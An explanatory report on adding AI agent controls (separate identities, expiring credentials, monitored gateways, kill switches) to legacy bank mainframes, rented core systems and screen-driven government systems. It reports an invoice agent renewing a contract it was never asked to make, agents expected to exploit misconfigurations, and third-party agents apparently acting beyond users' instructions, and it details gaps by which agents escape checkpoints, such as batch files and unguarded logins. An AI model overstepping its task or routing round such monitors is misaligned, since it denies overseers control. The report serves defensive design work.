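# Fitting AI Agent Controls to Old Banking, Industrial and Government Systems

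## What agent controls demand of the systems agents use

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A bank might use one to update a customer's record when the customer writes in with a new address. Security agencies and AI companies have published a lot of advice on controlling agents. Most of it is written for organizations that can grant access for minutes at a time, check and log every action, and stop the agent when something goes wrong. Whether a bank can do these things depends heavily on the system that holds the record, and many banks, plants and government offices run on systems that are older than the controls.

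### One address change, from model to database

An agent's model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access a database itself. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out any other actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes the harness as the layer of software that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and a place to run.

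For the address job, the harness gives the model the customer's letter and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Suppose one tool, "update_address", takes a customer number and an address. To use it, the model writes a tool call, which is a single request by an agent to another program. The call names the tool and fills in both inputs.

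The Model Context Protocol, a published specification for such requests, sets the next steps. A client inside the harness sends the call as a structured message to a server, the program that offers the tool. The server must validate the inputs, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. At the bank, the server then logs in to the customer-records system and issues a command that system accepts. The records system checks the login, writes the new address and returns a result. The model receives the result and determines whether the job is done.

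The login in that exchange often belongs to the server, not the agent. It is then a service account, a login for software rather than a person, often shared by several programs. The records system may be unable to distinguish this agent's requests from those of another agent or last night's billing run. The protocol does not solve this because it covers only the messages between client and server, not the older system behind them.

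### Why age does not make a system legacy

A legacy system is one still in use that its owner cannot easily change because of age, lost knowledge, expired support or the cost of downtime. British officials concluded in *Understanding legacy technology in government* (2018) that no single definition would work, because people used the word for systems that were impossible to update or inherited without adequate documentation, as well as for old ones.

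The British government has since settled on a definition. Its *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, from August 2026, covers systems whose continued use creates a "persistent, unacceptable burden or risk" and which nobody can any longer support or secure effectively or economically. The definition deliberately leaves out age. A system need meet only one of seven criteria, which include a lapsed contract, a shortage of people who know the system and a failure to meet minimum security standards. The American association of state chief information officers takes a similar position in a definition reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Legacy system*, pointing out that many old systems were designed for continued upgrades. So a thirty-year-old banking application with a support contract and programmers who can alter it may not count as legacy, while a six-year-old program whose supplier has folded may.

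Under the last British criterion, a system counts as legacy if it relies on another legacy system. The usual way to add controls to an old system is to put a gateway in front of it, a newer program that requests must pass through. A new gateway that controls agents' access to an old ledger could therefore count as legacy itself.

### The controls that six agencies recommend

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they want a long list of controls even for those. The two American agencies announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

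Before the address job starts, the agent should have its own identity, based on cryptographic keys or certificates that no other agent holds. The operator should keep a registry of agents and refuse any key not in it. For high-impact or privileged actions, the agencies call for just-in-time credentials, which are issued when a task needs them, cover only that task and expire when it ends.

Every request should then go to a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether this agent may take this action now. The agencies use a hypothetical customer-support agent to show why each request needs a new decision. The agent's owner grants it broad access at start-up, and it keeps relying on the stored approval. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use the agent to reach sensitive account functions, because the system doesn't check the approval again. The agencies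 call this exploiting a stale "allow" decision.

The remaining controls apply during and after the work. The operator should log the agent's use of tools in a form people can read, and keep the agent from writing to those logs. A person should approve actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. People should be able to watch and interrupt a task in progress, and to audit and reverse it afterwards.

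The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn of a gap in their own scheme, because the tools that carry out many of an agent's actions "may operate outside of the system's monitoring boundary". In the address job, the operator's log could contain a well-formed call to "update_address" and a reply reporting success. But the server's actions inside the records system between the call and the reply might be logged only under the service account's name, or not at all.

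An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it brings in agents. It should:

- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes a job needs, and withdraw raised privileges at once;
- check that each message is intact and fresh before acting on it;
- build on encrypted infrastructure with limits on the rate of requests;
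- test its plans for responding to incidents;
- admit only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts.

An owner who has inherited a system without adequate documentation already fails the last of these before introducing an agent. The others are difficult because the system receiving the agent's requests has to support each control. The agencies address their recommendations to the people who develop, sell and operate agents, but an agent's operator cannot make a records system recognise an expiry time.

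### What just-in-time access needs

The records system has to tell callers apart. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a classic tutorial on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. They used the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals use. A shared service account is a protection group whose members are programs. The bank cannot grant or revoke a permission for one member without doing the same for all of them.

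Permissions also have to be narrow. OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials for a particular task and resource, and to enforce authorisation separately at the affected resource. That second check can limit the agent to its task only if the resource has permissions that narrow. If the smallest one available is "update the customer file", an agent with a ten-minute credential can change any customer's record until the credential expires.

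Finally, access has to expire, even on connections that are already open. A bank can have a password manager change the service account's password after every task, but a session started with the old password may stay open until someone closes it.

A gateway can supply some of this. It stores the long-lived password to the records system and gives the agent a token that works for only one task. This makes the agent's access temporary and narrow, but the gateway still has permanent, broad access. An attacker who takes over the gateway or learns the password can therefore do everything the service account can do.

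### What monitoring needs

A monitored tool call passes through a checkpoint that can record, interpret and block it before it takes effect. A log alone can only record the call. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliably recording breaches could replace preventing them, and observed that designers rarely relied on this because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover a breach.

How easily a control can interpret a request depends on the request's form. A Model Context Protocol call is easy to interpret because it names a tool and labels its inputs. A server can also have selected inputs copied into the web request's header, so that network equipment can act on them without opening the message. Later in its path, the same request may become a numeric transaction code that only a now-retired programmer understood. A checkpoint there can store the code but has no basis for refusing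 it.

A request can be perfectly legible and still not show that an agent has gone beyond its task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. To catch this, a checkpoint needs information about the task as well as the payment, and an old payment system is unlikely to have a field for the task.

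Blocking takes time, and the systems on either side of the checkpoint have to allow for the delay. The protocol lets a server answer a call by asking for more input, and the client then resends the call with that input attached. This gives a person time to review the address change first. But an old system that expects an uninterrupted exchange may drop the connection while it waits. Agents can also outpace the people monitoring them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note.

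### Complete mediation

All of this assumes that the request goes through the checkpoint. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation, meaning that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They said it also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering earlier approvals. The 2026 advice against stale "allow" decisions applies the same principle to agents.

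A checkpoint therefore protects a system only if no other path to it exists. Besides the gateway, the customer records may be reachable through a maintenance login, a direct connection for the reporting team and an overnight job that loads changes from a file. If the agent can write to the folder that holds that file, it can change an address without making a monitored call to the records system.

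The bank can close such paths by setting the records system to accept connections only from the gateway. This subjects every user to the check but may break programs that have connected directly for years. Alternatively, the bank can confine the agent to a network from which it can reach only the gateway. This closes the other paths only to the agent and requires no change to the old system. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, recommends the second arrangement, with a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any necessary network access.

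Organisations have to confine an agent more tightly than a clerk. NIST and its partners tell them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A bank may have tolerated an unguarded maintenance login for twenty years because no employee had a reason to look for it, but that history is poor evidence that the login is safe with an agent on the same network.

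### Four things people call a kill switch

A kill switch halts an agent, but the term covers actions with quite different results. Suppose the agent has begun changing addresses in bulk and is getting them wrong.

| What the switch does | Effect on the address job | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | The model makes no further tool calls | Calls already sent, credentials that still work, other agents it started |
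| Cuts its access | The gateway or records system refuses new requests | Open sessions and queued jobs |
| Stops the process | The update run itself halts | Records half changed, and other work that depended on the run |
| Undoes the effects | The old addresses return | Letters already posted, data that someone has already read |

Any of the four needs reach, meaning that the person using it must know what there is to stop. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, tells organisations to catalogue service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident occurs. Many have not done so. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had previously unknown AI agents in their systems. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure should be treated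 with some caution. Reach can also be too wide. If an agent works through a shared service account, disabling the account also stops other jobs that use it, such as a billing run.

The system must also have a safe state, in which the owner can leave a process without causing harm. For a single address change, the record can simply keep the old address. A payment run halted midway, or a chemical process, may have no safe state. As Saul puts it, the question to settle in advance is "what can you isolate without breaking production?"

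When an organisation suspends an agent, OpenAI advises it to stop issuing credentials, end the agent's tasks and sessions, pass the revocation to every downstream system, and verify that previously granted access and delegated work have stopped. A downstream system that cannot receive the revocation will carry on with work already under way. Saltzer and Schroeder noted half a century ago that letting a user finish after the owner has withdrawn permission may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. A database largely avoids this dilemma if it treats a group of changes as one unit and discards them all when the group does not complete, but not if it writes each change as it comes.

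No switch can undo some of an agent's effects. OpenAI points out that having a person approve an agent's outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of confidential records. In the address job, the address change might prompt a separate program to mail a new bank card, and restoring the old address the next morning would not bring the card back.

### Built in, enforced in front, or missing

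A control on a given system can be built in, enforced in front, or missing. It is built in if the receiving system supplies what the control needs and applies it however a request arrives. It is enforced in front if a gateway or another compensating control supplies it. A compensating control is a safeguard that the owner places around a system because the system cannot support the intended one, and it covers only requests that pass through it. The control is missing if neither the system nor anything in front of it provides it.

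A single records system can have some controls built in, others enforced in front of it, and others missing. If the system keeps the previous version of every address and can restore it, reversal of the record is built in. If it recognises only one shared login, but a gateway gives each agent its own identity and a token that expires, the gateway enforces just-in-time access in front of the system. If nobody can halt the overnight run that sends new addresses to the card printer, a control to stop that process is missing, even if the bank can stop the agent quickly. If an agent can bypass the gateway, every control that depends on the gateway is missing for that agent.

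## A bank mainframe and temporary access

At many large banks, the customer-records system in the address example would run on a mainframe, a large computer built to handle very high volumes of transactions with almost no downtime. *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building*, a September 2026 post by Gil Peleg for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the Model Context Protocol, quotes a figure from IBM, which sells mainframes, that 44 of the world's top 50 banks use them. A bank's mainframe answers requests as they arrive during the day, such as card payments, balance checks and changes of address. It works through files of accumulated items at night in long runs called batch jobs, which post interest or print statements.

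A mainframe is not automatically a legacy system under the British definition, since IBM still releases new models and software versions. The bank's own programs may be, because many are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and the bank may no longer employ anyone who can change them safely. Age is mostly not an obstacle to just-in-time access on the mainframe itself, but it often is for the programs that run on it.

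### One request, from gateway to database

The server that receives the agent's tool call could be z/OS Connect, an IBM gateway that turns web-style requests into calls to programs on a mainframe running the z/OS operating system. According to IBM, the caller presents a credential, which can be a password, a certificate or a signed token. The gateway verifies the credential and checks whether the caller has the role the operation requires. It can also translate the caller's identity into a mainframe user ID and log the request.

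The gateway then contacts CICS, the transaction manager, which starts the right application program for each request. According to IBM's *CICS Security Guide* (2023), a request can carry two identities. The link user ID belongs to the connection, so here it identifies the gateway. The other user ID identifies the caller, and CICS can either trust the gateway's verification of it or require proof again.

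CICS next looks up the transaction, the CICS term for a named type of work such as changing a customer's details. It calls RACF (Resource Access Control Facility), IBM's mainframe security manager, to check whether the caller's user ID may run that transaction. If the connection has a link user ID, that ID needs permission too. RACF returns yes or no and logs the check.

If RACF approves the request, CICS starts the COBOL program, which runs under the caller's ID. When the program tries to use a file or call another program, CICS can check with RACF again, and RACF can allow reading but not updating. Administrators have to turn these resource checks on.

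Finally, the COBOL program updates the address in Db2, IBM's database. Db2 makes its own check on the authorisation ID that administrators have chosen for the connection from CICS. This can be the caller's ID or one fixed ID for a whole group of transactions, but with a fixed ID, Db2 cannot distinguish an agent from a branch clerk.

How useful these checks are depends on a gateway setting. z/OS Connect can pass the caller's identity to CICS, or it can use a functional identity, a single user ID for all callers. With a functional identity, CICS and RACF still run their checks, but always against the gateway's ID rather than the caller's.

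### PassTickets

RACF's PassTicket, a one-time password for one user ID and one application, predates AI agents. According to IBM's *PassTickets*, it must be used within ten minutes and works anywhere in z/OS that a password does. The gateway can generate one when the agent's job begins, so it need not store the account's password. If an administrator revokes the user ID, the gateway can still generate a PassTicket but cannot sign on with it.

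The ten-minute limit applies only to signing on. Everything a user does in a CICS session runs under the ID from the sign-on, so an agent that signs on at nine could still be working at noon. The limit is tighter on what IBM calls an untrusted connection, where every request must include its own credentials. If the bank wants a session to end after 15 minutes, it can have the gateway close it.

A PassTicket also doesn't narrow the agent's access. It signs the agent on as a user, with all of that user's permissions, and the "one application" may be a CICS system with hundreds of transactions.

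IBM's *RACF PassTickets Overview* (2023) explains that the scheme depends on a secret key. An attacker who steals the key from the gateway can make new tickets. Administrators can also allow a ticket to work more than once, using settings that Paice gives in *MQWEB and passtickets*, a practitioner's blog post. According to IBM's *Implementing PassTickets for secure sign-on*, a ticket is valid if its time stamp is within ten minutes of the receiving computer's clock in either direction, so a gateway whose clock is nine minutes fast would issue tickets that work for nineteen minutes.

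An agent that retries failed requests can get its user ID revoked through repeated failed PassTicket sign-ons. If that ID belongs to a shared service account, the revocation also locks out every other program that uses it.

### Transaction permissions, identities and audit records

The bank has to narrow the agent's access through RACF's transaction permissions. An administrator can allow the agent's user ID to run four transactions and no others, then withdraw that permission when the job ends. RACF works from an active copy of its rules, so the withdrawal takes effect only after the administrator refreshes that copy. IBM advises banks never to turn off transaction checks, because without them anyone who can reach CICS can run any transaction without signing on.

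Administrators can find out which permissions a job needs by putting RACF rules into warning mode, which allows and logs requests that the rules would otherwise refuse. IBM recommends against using this mode in production, so the bank would have to run the agent on a test system first.

The link user ID sets a second limit. Both it and the caller's ID need permission, so a caller never gets more access than the connection allows. IBM's example is an employee who can reach a resource from work but not from home. A bank could likewise let a clerk run 60 transactions directly but only four when an agent acts for the clerk through the gateway.

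For this to work, the caller's identity has to reach CICS. Nelson, an IBM engineer, explains in the talk *RACF Identity Propagation* that some applications put all their users under one shared RACF identity to avoid authenticating each one, which can compromise accountability. IBM's remedy was identity propagation. Suppose the bank's staff directory lists the agent as "address-agent-7". The gateway sends CICS that name and the name of the directory, RACF looks up the matching mainframe user ID, and CICS runs the transaction under that ID. The audit records can keep both the agent's directory name and its mainframe user ID.

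Identity propagation has gaps. Administrators can map many outside identities to one mainframe ID, which gives those callers identical permissions even though the records distinguish them. If a request arrives through Liberty, a Java server that runs inside CICS, the caller's original name does not appear in CICS's own transaction records or travel with the request to other CICS systems. CICS also trusts the identity the gateway sends, so an attacker who controls the gateway can pose as any user the connection permits.

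RACF logs its decisions on transactions and resources, and IBM (2014) notes that it also audits the creation and checking of PassTickets. An investigator can learn from these records which user ID ran the address-change transaction and when. However, the records do not show the agent's task, and RACF does not consider that task when it checks a transaction.

A bank that runs its own mainframe and keeps the software current already has most of what it needs for just-in-time access. It can set up separate identities, narrow permissions and expiring credentials without changing any COBOL programs. But the gateway has to close any session still open when access expires.

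### Where temporary access breaks down

The most common obstacle, and the easiest to fix, is a gateway that uses one service account for the agent, the mobile app and the branch system. IBM says this simplifies setup but warns that CICS then cannot secure or audit different users' requests separately. Anyone investigating an incident has to match CICS's records against the gateway's.

To make the repair, administrators change the definition of the connection in CICS and add a user directory to the gateway's configuration, as IBM's *Configuring distributed identity propagation* describes. Most of the labour is in working out what each caller needs, because callers that have shared a powerful account for years may depend on permissions nobody has written down. A bank could put off that work by giving agents a separate connection with its own link user ID and leaving the existing connection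 unchanged.

Permission rules inside old programs are harder to change. A CICS program can use the QUERY SECURITY command to check a user's permissions in RACF. IBM gives the example of a file that holds all customers' records, where the program lets staff see only those in their own region. If the program checks RACF, an administrator can add an agent to a region without changing the program. But a programmer in 1988 may have written the rule into the COBOL as a list of user IDs. The program might then refuse the agent's new ID or treat it as an ordinary clerk's, regardless of RACF's rules, until someone changes the code.

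Some transactions both read and change data. A customer-maintenance transaction, for example, might display a record and save any edits to it, and RACF's transaction check can only allow or refuse the whole transaction. With resource checks, the bank can let the agent's ID read the file but not update it, though the program may not work under that restriction. If it locks every record for update before displaying it, the agent cannot view any records. IBM describes a program that updates two files and is then denied access to a third because the user lacks permission, so the first two changes have to be reversed. The bank can instead have the gateway offer agents only a "view customer" operation, provided they have no other path to CICS. It could also split the transaction in two, which requires new code, though much less than rewriting the whole COBOL system.

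Batch jobs undermine temporary access because they can apply an agent's changes after its access has expired. Suppose the agent gets access from 4.45 p.m. to 5 p.m. and adds 3,000 address changes to a file for the night run. At 1 a.m. the batch job reads the file and makes the changes under the job's own user ID, which according to IBM is usually a functional one. RACF checks that ID and lets the job proceed. The agent's changes take effect eight hours after its access expired, even though every check worked correctly.

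Administrators can fix part of this in RACF by denying agents the permission needed to submit jobs that run under someone else's ID. That doesn't help when the agent's legitimate task is to add items to the file. For expiry to apply to those items, the job would have to check who added each one and whether their permission to do so was still valid, and an old file format may have no field for either. The compensating control is to hold the agent's items in a separate file until a person releases them. Stopping a payment run that has already started is harder.

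### An illustrative calculation

These invented numbers illustrate how much each change helps. Suppose a shared service account can run 400 types of transaction, 24 hours a day. Multiplying the two gives 9,600 transaction-hours, a rough measure of how much an agent using the account could reach in a day. The agent's one daily job takes 15 minutes and needs four types of transaction.

| Arrangement | Transaction types | Hours a day | Transaction-hours | What the bank has to change |
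|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account, always open | 400 | 24 | 9,600 | Nothing |
| Shared account, agent cut off after 15 minutes | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | Gateway setup |
| Agent's own identity, always open | 4 | 24 | 96 | Gateway, CICS and RACF setup |
| Agent's own identity for 15 minutes | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | The same setup, plus old code in some cases |

The time limit and the narrow identity are almost equally effective on their own, but the time limit is easier to bypass. In the second row, the shared account stays open all day because other programs need it. Only the gateway limits the agent to 15 minutes, so an agent that obtains the account's password is back to 9,600. In the last row, RACF refuses the other 396 types regardless of how the agent's ID reaches it.

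The bank can reduce its exposure from 9,600 to 100 without changing old code. It can also get from 100 to 1 without code changes if each of the four transactions does only one thing and takes its permissions from RACF. If one of them both displays and changes records, or contains its own list of user IDs, the bank has to alter that program or accept more exposure than the table shows.

The measure is crude. It gives a balance enquiry the same weight as a wire transfer, and it leaves out both the number of customers the agent can affect and the overnight batch job.

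### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Most published designs for agents on mainframes come from people who sell the products involved. One example is *Supercharge Your AI Agent with Live Mainframe Data Using z/OS Connect*, which Smithson (2025) wrote for IBM. An administrator adds one feature to the z/OS Connect gateway's configuration, and the bank's existing interfaces to CICS programs become tools an agent can call, with no changes to the programs themselves. In Smithson's demonstration, an agent looks up live customer and policy data in a sample insurance system to reason about fault in an accident. The people who set the roles on the bank's interfaces probably had a mobile app or a website in mind, so the bank should review those roles before it switches the feature on.

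IBM has also built a server for agents into CICS itself. *CICS 6.3 is AI Ready!* (Maloy, 2026), a set of slides by the head of IBM's CICS AI team, describes it as a tool for the people who run the mainframe. The server gives agents live data about programs, transactions, files and crash reports. In the slides' example, an agent investigating a failed transaction finds that someone has disabled the program behind it. The server's work runs under its own transaction, so administrators can set permissions for it and identify it in the audit records. The server is on by default from version 6.3, but callers still need the role required for CICS's existing management interface. In *Request for Documentation on MCP Server Function Capabilities* (2026), posted on the IBM Ideas Portal in January 2026, a customer complained that the documentation lacked detail on what the server could do. Without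 that detail, an administrator will struggle to decide who should have the role. The Open Mainframe Project (2026) reports a similar demonstration by another IBM engineer, who connected an agent to Zowe, a set of open-source mainframe tools.

In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Peleg points out that a programmer can give an agent on an ordinary computer a command line, which it can use to improvise when it has no suitable tool. Much mainframe data can't be reached from any command line, so someone has to deliberately build and authorise each of the agent's capabilities. The post is most useful on identity. Peleg suggests running each call under the mainframe identity of the person who asked for it. The component that vouches for that identity could make work run as any user, so it should be small and offer a fixed list of operations.

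Running the agent as the clerk is hard to reconcile with the advice of the six cyber security agencies that every agent should have its own identity. RACF would apply the clerk's limits, but the records may not show whether the clerk or the agent made a change. A separate link user ID for agents would meet both aims, because the request would carry the identities of the clerk and the agent connection.

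In *Why AI agents are becoming a control problem for banks*, George argues for a single gateway that applies a bank's existing permissions to agents and shields old systems from them. George runs a company that sells software to banks, so he has a commercial interest in this recommendation. Still, one useful warning sign in the article is a fall in traffic through a bank's usual applications, which may mean that agents have found another way in.

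Banks have also had the identity problem with third-party agents. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked these agents because the banks cannot easily tell whether a customer has authorised an agent's actions. The problem is easier to solve for a bank's own agents, since the bank can issue their identities.

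### Banks that rent their core system

Small banks mostly cannot make these changes because they rent their account and payment software from a core provider, an outside company that runs it for many banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes the problem in *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (Federal Register, 2025). The request cites a survey in which the three largest providers served more than 70% of depository institutions in 2022, and the largest served 42%.

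Small banks told the OCC that some providers used dated programming languages, restricted outside companies' products, and limited or charged for access to the bank's own data. Any of these can block a control on agents. A bank can't put its own gateway in front of the core system if the contract forbids outside software, and it can't give an agent a separate identity if the provider won't create one. Changing provider is expensive, and several banks complained of termination costs and long contracts. Other banks said some providers' interfaces let outside software connect with few restrictions, so two banks of the same size can face quite different limits.

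The ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, told the OCC in January that legacy core systems made it harder for its members to modernise. In March the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, spoke of an "uneven commercial negotiating relationship" between small banks and their providers, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould fleshes out goals for core provider review*. Gould also suggested that AI could help small lenders compete, but a lender can hardly use an agent for this if its provider won't let the agent connect.

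Regulators have begun to put pressure on the providers. On 11 September 2026, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced it together with a statement on core providers. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list that statement as concerning "risk-based supervision" of some services that providers sell to community banks. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that, according to the regulators, providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' due diligence. Closer supervision could help a bank find out which controls its provider has, but the provider would still have to create the agent's identity and set its permissions. Until then, a small bank that wants to use an agent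 may have to send it through the same terminal screens that staff use.

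## Agents working through screens built for people

Outside software can reach many government claims, benefits and purchasing systems, and some small banks' core systems, only through the screens their staff use. It can operate these systems as a clerk does, by reading the screen and typing. Organisations have automated this way for decades because it requires no change to the old system. The drawback is that any checkpoint in front of the system then has to evaluate keystrokes.

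### How software operates a screen

The oldest case is the mainframe terminal. IBM introduced its 3270 terminals in 1971, and in a session of this kind the mainframe sends a full screen of text, commonly 24 rows of 80 characters, and marks the fields where the user may type. The terminal sends nothing back until the user presses Enter or a function key. It then sends one message containing a code for the key, the cursor position and the contents of any fields the user changed. Staff now mostly use an emulator, a program that imitates the terminal on an ordinary computer and that other software can control. To look up a customer, a script types the customer number, sends Enter, waits for the next screen and copies the characters at, say, row 5, columns 20 to 45.

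Robotic process automation extends this method to web pages and desktop programs, using scripted software robots. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, calls its robots bots. They copy data, fill in forms, sign in to applications and send emails, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). In a later review, the office described them as rules-based software. They are not AI agents, because a developer sets out the steps in advance.

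An AI agent that operates a computer works in a loop. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model replies with a tool call, such as a click at a point 412 pixels across and 630 down, or a line of text to type. The harness carries out the call and sends the model a new screenshot. Some harnesses also send a text description of the buttons and fields, if the program provides one.

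Unlike with a script, nobody can read the agent's steps before it runs. Its access is also harder to narrow. An operator can withhold a tool for changing addresses, such as "update_address", but an agent that can click and type can do whatever the logged-in user can.

### The GSA's bots and their rules

The General Services Administration began using bots in 2018, after the Office of Management and Budget recommended them to federal agencies for repetitive work. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 decommissioned ones. Developers built the bots, and employees called custodians ran them. The auditors, who worked from October 2022 to March 2024, were concerned that a bot could quickly make thousands of changes before anyone noticed an error in its logic.

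The GSA's own policy set three monitoring rules, and the GSA Office of Inspector General found that the programme had followed none of them.

| Rule | Purpose | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers when a bot reads, writes or moves more data than authorised | The programme never developed the ability to do it |
| Weekly log reviews by custodians | Find errors in a bot's logic or processing | Nobody had given custodians access to the logs |
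| Annual review of each bot | Decide whether the bot may stay in use | The programme did not complete the reviews |

Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's security requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, the GSA published a revised policy that dropped all three rules. The managers may have been right about baseline monitoring, because it is hard to measure how much data a bot takes in when it reads from screens. But an administrator can give a custodian access to a log without changing any old system.

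The policy also required each system's security plan to list the bots that used the system. The auditors chose 20 bots and read the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. None of the plans met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots at all. Ten plans failed to list and authorise the non-human accounts that the GSA uses to run bots. When the GSA learned of these failures, it turned the requirement into "suggested actions". The auditors chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, so the proportions may not hold for the other five systems that bots used.

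The GSA also failed to withdraw access reliably when it retired bots, so its programme was a long way from just-in-time access. GSA policy allowed 14 days to remove access once someone no longer needed an account. The 24 decommissioned bots had 56 custodians, and the GSA missed the deadline for 55 of them. Seven custodians of a bot that handled personal data, including social security numbers, kept their access for almost ten months after the bot was retired. According to the programme's director, the 13 developers never lost theirs. The director said that when the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire a bot.

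The GSA accepted all seven recommendations but disputed part of the finding. It maintained that its updated policy kept bots secure and that the 14-day rule covered only notifying account managers. It agreed to restore the requirement on security plans and improve how it removed access. It also objected to the auditors' warning about speed, saying its controls made it "technically impossible for a bot to erroneously delete thousands of records" before the agency noticed. The auditors, who reported no case of a bot destroying records, answered that they had described a general risk of such programmes, not a finding.

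As part of its assurance, the GSA said a bot could not delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". That is reasonable for a script, because a reviewer can search it for delete commands. It would not apply to an AI agent using the same screens, because the agent decides which button to press as it works.

The audit describes the programme as it was in 2024 and earlier. An undated status page from the GSA Office of Inspector General lists four of the audit's seven recommendations as still open, including the one to assess whether the monitoring controls work. The office's later *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* covers a different audit, from November 2023, and found that the agency had taken appropriate action on it. The 2023 audit had found that the GSA's claim that bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year was unreliable.

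### One approval, written two ways

Access to the logs would have helped the GSA's custodians only if the entries showed what a bot had done. Suppose a government office processes claims on a terminal system. One screen lists fifteen claims, and pressing F5 approves the one on the cursor's row. The office wants to let an agent approve claims of up to $1,000.

If the claims system had a programming interface, the agent could send "approve claim 1234 for $900". On the terminal, it moves the cursor and sends "press F5 at row 12". The claims system does the same thing in both cases, but with the terminal, a checkpoint between the agent and the system receives a keystroke and a screen position instead of the action, claim number and amount.

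| What the checkpoint needs to know | "Approve claim 1234 for $900" | "Press F5 at row 12" |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Approve | Depends on what F5 does on this screen |
| The claim | 1234 | Whichever claim is in row 12 |
| The amount | $900 | The figure in row 12, if the screen shows one |
| Whether it is within the limit | Compare 900 with 1,000 | Unknown until the checkpoint has the other three |

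To interpret the agent's keystrokes, the checkpoint has to track the whole session. It needs a copy of the last screen the claims system sent, so it has to sit where it can read the traffic unencrypted. If the amount appears only on an earlier screen, the checkpoint has to store that screen too. Someone also has to write a map of each screen the office uses, recording, for example, that F5 means approve, that the claim number is in columns 3 to 8 and that the amount is in columns 60 to 65.

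Actions are harder to check when an agent works from pictures of the screen, because the checkpoint receives a click at a pair of coordinates and has to work out what was there. On a web page, it can often look up the button's label in the page's code. A remote desktop connection sends only an image of another computer's screen, so the checkpoint has to read the image and may misread a number.

Suppose an update to the screen layout makes the name column one character wider, which moves the amount from columns 60–65 to 61–66. The checkpoint still reads columns 60–65, so it misses the last digit and reads a $9,000 claim as $900. It lets the approval through and logs the wrong amount. If the update also moves "approve" from F5 to F6, the checkpoint will block harmless keystrokes and let approvals through unchecked.

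A scripted robot often fails after a change like this, so somebody at least learns that the screen is different. If it keeps running, it may do the wrong thing. For example, if a new line of text above the list pushes every claim down a row, a script that always presses F5 at row 12 approves the claim above the intended one. An AI agent will usually read the new layout and carry on correctly. The agent is therefore more reliable than the script, but the checkpoint can be the only part that breaks, with nothing to alert anyone.

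The simplest protection is for the checkpoint to compare the screen's title and column headings with its map and refuse everything if they differ. The agent then stops work until someone updates the map. The office has to accept that interruption, or staff will turn the check off.

A better arrangement is for the office to build a gateway, so that the agent never operates the terminal directly. The gateway offers one named operation, "approve claim", with a claim number and an amount as inputs. It checks the request against the limit and then operates the terminal with an ordinary script. Before pressing F5, the script reads the row again and confirms that the claim number and amount match. This puts the control in front of the old system and produces a log of requests that a person can understand. The script still needs maintenance when a screen changes, and somebody has to write an operation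 for each job, so the office loses much of the convenience of an agent that can use any screen.

### Agents using customers' logins

A gateway like that works for an organisation's own agents but has no effect on a stranger's agent that comes in through the public website.

*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 22 October 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, although most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

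The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. It is also unclear how often agents departed from their instructions, because the banks often cannot tell. One executive described struggling to distinguish one agent from another. Pape (2026) had reported a similar warning in June, in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Two industry leaders said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

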